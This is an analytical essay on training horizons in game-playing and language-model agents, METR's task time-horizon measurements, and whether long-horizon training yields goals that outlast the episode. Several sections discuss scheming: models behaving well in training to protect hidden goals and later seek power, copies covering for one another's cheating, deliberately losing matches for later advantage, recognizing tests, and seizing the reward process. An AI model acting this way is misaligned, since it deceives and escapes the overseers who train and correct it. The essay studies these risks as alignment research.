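| Learned value function | Yes | Often none, with whole attempts compared instead; *T1* trained one |
| Practice | About 45,000 years of one game | Far fewer attempts, spread over many tasks; 1,170 environments in *TEV* |
| Simulation and replay | Thousands of matches at once | Possible for many computer tasks, rarely for tasks that involve people or slow events |

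AlphaStar resembles language-model agents in some ways, since it first learned from human games and then trained on an undiscounted result. Like other game-playing agents, it also used a value function and practiced one game at length.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

An agent's "horizon" can mean the discount horizon used in training, the length of its tasks, or how far ahead its goals reach. Developers train language-model agents without a discount, so their horizon could be called unlimited in the first sense. Writers who describe horizons of hours or days are using the second sense, and those who worry about models with long-term goals are concerned with the third.

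The discount horizon describes the training objective, as it did for the game agents. The task time horizon describes performance. It is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model's span of concern is how far into the future its goals extend. Developers choose the discount horizon and evaluators can measure the task time horizon, but nobody has a standard way to measure the span of concern.

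Consider three imaginary agents:

| Agent | Discount horizon | Task time horizon | Span of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer that fixes bugs in 20-minute episodes | Unlimited within the episode | 40 hours | Until the tests run |
| A weak office assistant, trained on day-long episodes | Unlimited within the episode | 5 minutes | Until the end of the day |
| A financial adviser, trained with γ = 0.9 per turn | 10 turns | 10 minutes | Decades |

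A programming agent that completes in 20 minutes what would take a person a week has a task time horizon far longer than any period it has worked or planned for. An assistant can have an objective that gives full weight to results at the end of the day but be too unreliable to achieve them. A model that gives financial advice can learn from human writing to prefer a secure retirement to a quick profit, and keep that preference after short reinforcement learning. These combinations are possible because different processes determine a model's task time horizon, the weight its objective gives to later results, and its span of concern. The definitions alone do not show whether training over long episodes tends to lengthen a model's span of concern.

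A task can have a long time horizon without requiring much foresight. Converting 200 files to a new format would take a person 20 hours at six minutes per file, but an agent can check each file immediately, and an error in one does not affect the others. Choosing between two database designs might take a person only an hour, yet the consequences may appear months later.

### What METR measures

METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of task time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, including 66 new short ones, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve to each model's results. In its standard form, the probability that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

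P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 1, the model would complete 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks. The same model therefore has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and of 3 hours at 80%, so a figure without a success rate means little.

METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. These figures are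 second-hand, and "about a work week" is too vague to compare closely with earlier measurements.

Models did much worse on the new tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

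METR's time-horizon estimates are very uncertain, and METR's David Rein has called the measurement "extremely noisy" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks that drove the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. By then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this estimate and explains that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take on them. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval spans about 13 months of progress.

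METR also lists ways in which its original tasks differ from real work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* bases a critique on them. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few limit the use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes. The last difference matters most for foresight. Planning ahead gives an agent a clear advantage when mistakes are permanent, as in Sokoban, but persistence may be enough if the agent can notice and undo its errors.

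Two reanalyses show which parts of the measurement are reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 40 hours could then be anything from about 17 to 92. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AI systems, so increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

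Measurements of everyday use give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026 on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents thus probably succeed half the time on tasks of around two or three hours. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

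Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. He calculates that estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined. Naam notes that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Real requests can also be ambiguous or impossible, although Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for this. The remaining gap suggests that benchmarks leave out some of what makes real work hard, so METR's figures are better evidence of the rate of progress than of how long an agent can work unsupervised.

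### Which lessons carry over from the games

The finding most likely to carry over to language-model agents is that an agent can be trained on a learned estimate of an outcome before the outcome is known. This method isn't specific to games. If a critic predicts that a half-finished program is unlikely to work, it can penalize the bad decision before the final test. T1's critic and the argument in *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* suggest that this could work, but neither shows that a critic can predict outcomes as far ahead as OpenAI Five's did.

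A critic for language-model agents also has a harder task in one respect, because two software projects may have little in common, while OpenAI Five's value function was trained on similar positions millions of times. Pretraining could make up for some of this, because a model trained on many programs can judge an unfamiliar one, but it is still unclear how well this ability generalizes.

OpenAI Five succeeded without a hierarchy, and language-model agents probably can too. In GRPO, one policy writes the plan, chooses each command and gives the final answer. Developers don't need a separate high-level policy, because the model can write a list of sub-tasks and follow it. This weakens the expectation that long tasks need a hierarchy designed in advance. However, language models learn from human text how to divide work into parts, so their success doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone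 would discover the division. The same caution applies to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which also relied on human knowledge, through scripted item purchases and build orders from human games respectively.

Other results depend more heavily on the games. Self-play requires a contest with a clear winner. OpenAI could raise the discount horizon during training because its agent already received rewards at every delay, from a few seconds to the end of the match. A language-model agent that receives a single undiscounted grade has no discount horizon to raise. The huge amount of practice depended on copies of a single game that ran fast and took little compute.

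### When the outcome never arrives

OpenAI Five learned from estimates of outcomes before most of them had occurred, but each match continued, and later segments showed whether the estimates had been right. A language-model agent can lack this correction. For example, an agent might write a plan for reorganizing a hospital's appointments, and a judge might grade it within minutes. If the hospital uses the plan, its effects appear over the next year, but the training system never receives data about them.

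The difference shows up in a simple calculation. Suppose a value function gives some type of situation an 80% chance of success, when the real chance is 50%. If training observes the outcomes and each round removes a fifth of the error on average, the error after n rounds is

0.3 × 0.8ⁿ

After ten rounds the estimate has fallen to about 53%. If the outcomes are never observed during training, the factor is 1 instead of 0.8, and the estimate stays at 80% regardless of the number of rounds.

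More training can make the problem worse, because the policy keeps moving towards whatever the judge overrates. Suppose the judge gives an ambitious hospital plan 0.8 and a modest one 0.6, but the ambitious plan works 50% of the time and the modest one 70%. A critic trained on these grades can learn to predict them perfectly, and the agent will then choose the ambitious plan every time. A longer discount horizon would not help, because training includes no reward for the real outcome.

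Developers mostly train agents on tasks where this problem is small. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check an answer at once. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. The weak results on METR's judgement tasks fit this explanation, but they could also have other causes, such as people scoring less consistently than a program does. There are too few tasks to tell these causes apart.

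A language model learns something about outcomes that take a long time to appear, because its pretraining text describes the results of many past decisions. This may give it reasonable expectations about familiar kinds of plans. But people are more likely to write about some outcomes than others, and because the text describes people's decisions, the model cannot learn from it how its own plans tend to fail.

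Developers could supply some of the missing correction by training on past cases with known results, or by recording the results of an agent's real work and using them in later training. Past cases are quicker, but they show only what followed from the decision people made, so nobody knows how a different decision by the agent would have turned out. Recording the agent's own results avoids this, but it brings back the problem of old data that led OpenAI to stop waiting for whole matches. If a result arrives a year later, developers have probably replaced the model that did the work.

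## Do long horizons produce goals that outlast the episode?

A model's goals could reach further into the future than anything its training rewarded. This worries safety researchers because a model with goals that extend past training might behave well during training only to keep those goals intact, and later use its position to gain power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this scheming in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). According to one argument, training over long horizons makes such goals more likely. The game agents seem like relevant evidence because they learned to value results thousands of decisions away, but how much they show depends on what counts as an episode.

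### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith's "intuitive episode" is whatever unit the developers choose to call an episode, usually because it seems natural and they give a reward at the end of it. It might be one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot.

Joe Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to optimize. Consequences that occur after it ends cannot affect the updates to the model. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, because no update responds to anything later, but it can be much shorter. A beyond-episode goal is one that concerns what happens after the incentivized episode ends.

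Developers can easily mistake one kind of episode for the other. Language models learn by predicting the next token, but Carlsmith points out that training a transformer, the usual design for these models, also adjusts how the network processes one token according to how much that helps it predict later ones. A developer who treats each token as an episode could therefore wrongly conclude that training never pushes the model to think further ahead.

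Carlsmith's incentivized episode includes only consequences that happen and then influence the updates. If a supervisor rewards a plan today because she predicts that it will make money in five years, the episode does not extend to five years, however good her prediction is. He admits that the boundary is hard to define precisely. A reader who commented on the report thought the concept was confused, and suggested that some of what Carlsmith rules out by definition may just be rare.

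### Where OpenAI Five's episode ended

OpenAI Five trained on 34-second segments of play, but the incentivized episode was longer because value estimates linked each segment to the rest of the match.

When a hero leaves its lane 90 seconds before a tower falls, the fall affects how training treats the same decision in later matches. The consequence therefore happens before it influences the policy, as Carlsmith's definition requires.

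Training pushed OpenAI Five to optimize only up to the end of the match, because there was no later state whose value could count towards the final step. Its intuitive episode and its incentivized episode were therefore both one match. This is even clearer for AlphaGo, whose training labelled every position with the result of the game it came from.

Discounting complicates this picture because direct pressure can be stronger or weaker. The incentivized episode was one match throughout the training run, but the pressure to win at first had a practical effect on only a few minutes of the match. As OpenAI lengthened the discount horizon, that effect spread to the whole match.

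### The argument step by step

The argument from long horizons to scheming has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training on longer horizons produces reasoning that weighs later consequences.
2. Concern about later consequences need not stop where the training signal stops.
3. Therefore long-horizon training makes beyond-episode goals, and with them scheming, more likely.

The game cases support the first premise. When OpenAI continued training a skilled agent at longer discount horizons, the agent won more often, and decoders trained on its hidden state could predict its attacks up to 90 seconds ahead. Neither result establishes how far ahead the agent looked, and "reasoning" may be too strong a word for what it did.

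The games provide no evidence on the second premise. Each match started afresh, so nothing in one match affected the next. An agent that wants to win the current match should therefore make the same moves and earn the same reward as one that wants to win as many matches as possible. Training cannot favor either goal over the other, and an observer cannot tell the two agents apart.

A model with a beyond-episode goal must meet further conditions before it would scheme. It has to understand that it is in training, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness, expect that good behavior now will protect its goal, and have a goal that more power would serve. Carlsmith thinks that very resource-hungry goals, such as maximizing something over all of space and time, lead to scheming much more reliably than others. A model that wants the report it wrote yesterday to remain accurate has a beyond-episode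 goal but little reason to seek power. The game agents had no information about their training, so they cannot show how often these conditions are met.

### An effect that outlasted the match

In one respect OpenAI Five's matches did influence later ones, because their results changed which opponents it met. As Berner and colleagues explain, OpenAI kept a pool of past versions and added the current one after every ten updates to the published network. Each version in the pool had a score q, and the chance of choosing it for a match was proportional to e^q. When the current agent beat a past version, the system lowered that version's score by

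0.01 / (N × p)

where N is the number of versions in the pool and p is the chance of choosing that version. When the current agent lost, the score stayed the same.

Suppose the pool holds 100 versions, all equally likely to appear. One win against a version lowers its score by 0.01 and its chance of appearing from 1% to about 0.99%. About 50 wins cut that chance in half. Versions that the agent beat easily therefore became rare faster than versions that gave it trouble, so the agent's wins made its future opponents harder.

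An agent that wanted to win as many matches as possible over the whole training run would have had a reason to throw some of them. Suppose it beats one old version 99% of the time and the others 60% of the time on average. Losing to the old version on purpose costs about one win now, and it keeps that version's chance of appearing about 0.01 percentage points higher than a win would have done. In each later match against a past version, this is worth

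0.0001 × (0.99 − 0.60) ≈ 0.00004 wins

If the pool otherwise stayed the same, later gains would make up for the deliberate loss after roughly 26,000 matches against past versions. Such matches were a fifth of the total, so this would take about 130,000 matches overall, far fewer than the roughly half billion that OpenAI Five played.

Training gave the agent no way to learn that losing deliberately would bring easier opponents. Its observations described only the current match, so it never saw the opponent pool or the scores. The easier opponents would have appeared in other matches, and no value estimate linked the end of one match to the start of another. But a deliberate loss would have left every hero 5 points worse off within the match, so training would have made it less likely.

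This reading is inferred from the training rules. Berner and colleagues report no test of whether the pool affected the agent's incentives. The agent's play could not settle the question either, because an agent indifferent to later matches would try to win every match, and so would an agent that cared about them but did not know about the pool.

### Why longer episodes might matter anyway

Carlsmith thinks that longer episodes raise the probability of beyond-episode goals "at least somewhat", even though training on them does not directly reward such goals. In his example, training on month-long episodes can penalize a model for ignoring what happens three weeks after an action, but not for ignoring distant galaxies in five trillion years. If the model gave up reward within the month for the sake of the galaxies, training would penalize it, as it would with five-minute episodes. The basic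 objection to expecting beyond-episode goals therefore applies equally at both lengths.

Carlsmith expects a difference mainly because he suspects that real models may be messy, with goals spread across habits of attention, beliefs and rules of thumb. If a model instead had a clean "goal slot" connected to a general ability to achieve goals, changing the goal would be enough to redirect it. In a messy model, training would have to build many future-oriented parts before the model could scheme, and long episodes would already have built some of them. The model would be used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them.

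He also has the intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about five minutes, but says he can't justify it. Appealing to simplicity does not obviously help, because "five minutes" is not clearly a simpler idea than "a month".

Carlsmith notes that goals do not come with time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a math problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and nothing in that goal makes it expire after five minutes. Models may also measure time in their own units, such as tokens or simulated steps. A limit of 100 clicks per task, learned in training, need not become a limit in days when the model works in the real world.

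But training punishes a beyond-episode goal whenever it leads the model to sacrifice reward within the episode. In Carlsmith's example, the math model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that this is more likely to succeed. The letter earns no reward, so training makes such letters less likely. Developers can also test for these goals deliberately. If a model has learned to pursue gold coins, they can offer it more coins after the episode in exchange for fewer during it, and train against accepting. Carlsmith warns that this works best before the model has situational awareness, since a schemer that recognizes the test could decline the offer as part of its strategy.

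In principle, training could also create a beyond-episode goal because scheming earns reward. A model with a slightly wrong short-term goal might score better if that goal became long-term and gave it a reason to do what training rewards. But gradient descent improves a network through tiny changes, each of which would have to raise the reward. Carlsmith doubts that a small change could create such a goal, and compares it to making someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting a few synapses. He does not rule it out, because networks have so many parameters that a gradual route may exist even if people cannot picture one.

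Episode length may also matter less than what the reward assesses. A company that wants a model to maximize next year's profit cannot run many year-long episodes, so it might use episodes of a few minutes and reward decisions that look profitable in the long run. If this works as intended, the model learns a goal that extends a year ahead. Developers already do something similar when they train chatbots to refuse to help build a bomb, since they want the refusal even if the bomb would not go off for a decade. A 20-minute episode graded on its likely effects over decades could therefore teach longer-term goals than a 45-minute match of Dota 2.

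Rewarding predicted results has its own risk. An evaluator might correctly predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss that it would also do great harm. Waiting three years to give the reward would reveal the harm. Without that information, several long-term goals earn the same reward, and training may instill the wrong one.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, was more skeptical in a 2026 interview with the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, where he stressed that he spoke only for himself. He expects developers to run reinforcement learning over a week, or a month at most, not a year. He thinks the natural prediction is that models learn to get as much reward as they can within that time, while taking over the world seems to him to need goals that extend significantly further into the future. He finds it plausible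 that short-term habits could generalize to longer-term ones and knows of no argument that rules this out, but he doesn't consider it the default.

Carlsmith claims that longer episodes increase the risk, and Shah claims that the risk is not the expected outcome. These claims are compatible, and neither Carlsmith nor Shah has evidence of how large the increase is. Carlsmith also raises a danger that does not depend on the second premise. A model whose only goal is reward within a month-long episode has a reason to help seize control of the reward process if the plan would yield reward within the month. Longer episodes give more such plans time to succeed, even if the model's goals never outlast the episode.

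### Seeking reward beyond the episode

A model's goal beyond the episode could be reward itself. A model that seeks reward might care only about the reward for its current episode, or about the reward that all copies of it will ever receive. The second kind of model has a reason to protect its future, and it might cooperate with other copies to do so.

One reason to expect the wider goal is that people write about an AI model as a single thing with a name, so a model that learns from their text may identify with all its copies before reinforcement learning begins. Developers strengthen this tendency when they train a consistent character across conversations. If episodes never affect each other, reinforcement learning is also unlikely to remove the wider goal because, as with the two imaginary Dota 2 agents, a model with that goal makes the same moves and earns the same reward as one without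 it.

When episodes interact, a model that cares about reward beyond its own episode can earn less. Suppose that one copy of a model cheats on a task, and a second copy earns a reward for reporting honestly whether the first one cheated. If the second copy cares about all copies, it may cover for the first so that the developers do not close the loophole, and it then loses the reward for honesty. Similarly, when several copies work on one program and each receives a grade for its own part, a copy that helps another has less time for its own work. Training would then favor models that care only about the current episode.

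Training might instead teach the model to hide its wider goal until training is over, though the model would have to understand how training affects it and act on this consistently. The two kinds of reward seeker differ only in whose reward they count, so a small change to the network might be enough to turn one into the other. This makes it easier for training to remove the wider goal, but also easier for that goal to return later, when copies in everyday use leave notes for each other. On present evidence, the narrower goal seems somewhat more likely where episodes interact, and the question is open where they don't.

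### Experiments on incentives across episodes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a learner meant to care only about the present would act for the sake of later rounds. Their agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but its opponent is its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
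|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1, so the average reward is 0 for an agent that always cooperates and −0.5 for one that always defects. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, which made each round its own episode, so a learner that responds only to immediate reward should defect.

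A simple policy-gradient learner, trained with the same broad family of methods as OpenAI Five, almost always defected. Under population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, agents from large populations often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards were the same. A learner that cooperated in the previous round starts the next one in a better position, so it tends to score higher when the system compares learners, and get copied. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made cooperation more common.

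Cooperation could appear even without a population. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0. The cause lies in how it averages. If both previous choices were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent tends to repeat itself. Suppose that 80% of its choices match the previous one. Then the averages are

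cooperating: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2

defecting: 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3

Cooperating now looks better, although defecting would give a higher reward in every round. The learner wrongly attributes the benefit of its past cooperation to cooperating now.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to the next. This brought cooperation close to the level of the simple learners, though it still reached up to 20% when ten learners were compared after every step. The remedy did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender. There, population-based training sped up changes in users' interests and in who used the service, which made clicks easier to predict. This method caused more change than ordinary training only when the recommender's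 accuracy was above 60%. Weaker learners apparently failed to find the incentive, so a weak system that does not show this behavior may start to as it improves.

Any selection among trained agents can favor those that plan beyond a single episode. Carlsmith gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which 1,000 StarCraft agents play 100 games each, learning as they go, and the developers keep only the agent that does best in the last game. An agent able to sacrifice early games to do better in the last one would have an advantage, even though each game looks like a separate episode.

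OpenAI practiced a mild form of such selection. When it introduced a new action or game rule gradually and the agent's rating fell, it returned to an earlier version and tried again more slowly, so the discarded versions had no influence on the final agent. Carlsmith considers selection by researchers much weaker than gradient descent. OpenAI's run is consistent with his view, since it involved about twenty major changes, compared with about seven million gradient steps.

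Krueger and colleagues' results show that the incentivized episode can be longer than the intuitive one without anyone intending it. They don't support the argument's second premise, that an agent's concern extends past the incentivized episode. In the policy-gradient test, the agent cooperated because selection favored cooperation. Its whole policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting, so it had nothing that could properly be called a goal.

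### Does a language model's time span generalize?

Several recent studies examine whether training at one length affects behavior at another, but most measure ability rather than goals. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that receive a goal as an input. It defines horizon generalization as becoming better at reaching distant goals after practice on nearby ones, and proves that policies with this property exist. Under certain assumptions, the key condition is that planning makes no difference to the policy. For example, an agent heading for a distant town should act as it would if its goal were the next junction on the best route. Such an agent reaches goals it never practiced, but people still choose the goals.

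A model that learns short tasks may still fail at longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on four-step workflows. It completed all 20 test tasks of that length, 5 of 20 with eight steps and none of 20 with 16. A model of the same size trained on 16-step workflows completed 17 of 20, so the longer tasks were learnable at that size. The researchers tested their larger models only at the lengths they had trained on, so it is unclear whether size would help. Since ability can fail to transfer from four steps to eight, it is not safe to assume that concern for later consequences transfers from a week to a decade. It still might, because a model could care about an outcome that it cannot bring about.

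Training on longer attempts seems to strengthen an agent's tendency to keep going, which is closer to a disposition than an ability. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained to use a computer terminal on recorded attempts of different lengths, labelled 4K to 16K. Agents trained on the shortest attempts gave up too early. Those trained on the longest recovered best from setbacks but also kept working on tasks they had already solved. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds of work, while the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23. On another task, the 16K agent often had a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the program while trying to fix it.

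The difference between five successes and three could easily be chance, but a broader measure shows the same pattern. Of the 8K agent's successful runs, 89% finished within 20 rounds, compared with 81% for the 16K agent. So a habit from long training can persist in tasks where it brings no benefit, which is roughly what the second premise needs. But the extra work took place within the episode, and failing to stop sooner doesn't show that an agent cares about what happens after the episode ends.

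Researchers have made more progress on identifying whose approval a model seeks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. For each version, the researchers had the model act on behalf of one authority, kept the attempts that matched that authority's wishes, and rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the authority looked like the model's own aim. They trained on these attempts to produce models with known motives, then tested whether their method could identify each motive. The motives differ in whom the model tries to please but not in how long it cares. The same training procedure could produce one model that seeks reward for the current episode and another that seeks it for all later ones, and a method that told them apart would help to settle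 the question.

To test the second premise directly, developers would also have to vary the length of training episodes. They could train copies of one language model on similar tasks with episodes of, say, ten minutes, a day and a week. They would then offer each copy a choice between doing the current task better and leaving something useful for a later one, without training on the choices. If the copies trained on longer episodes gave up more of their current performance, that would be evidence that long horizons extend concern past the episode. The original model would need the same test, because it may already have picked up concern for the distant future from human writing. The benefits to the later task would have to be easy to see, or the test would measure foresight instead of concern. A capable model might still recognize the test and choose whatever it expected the developers to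 prefer.
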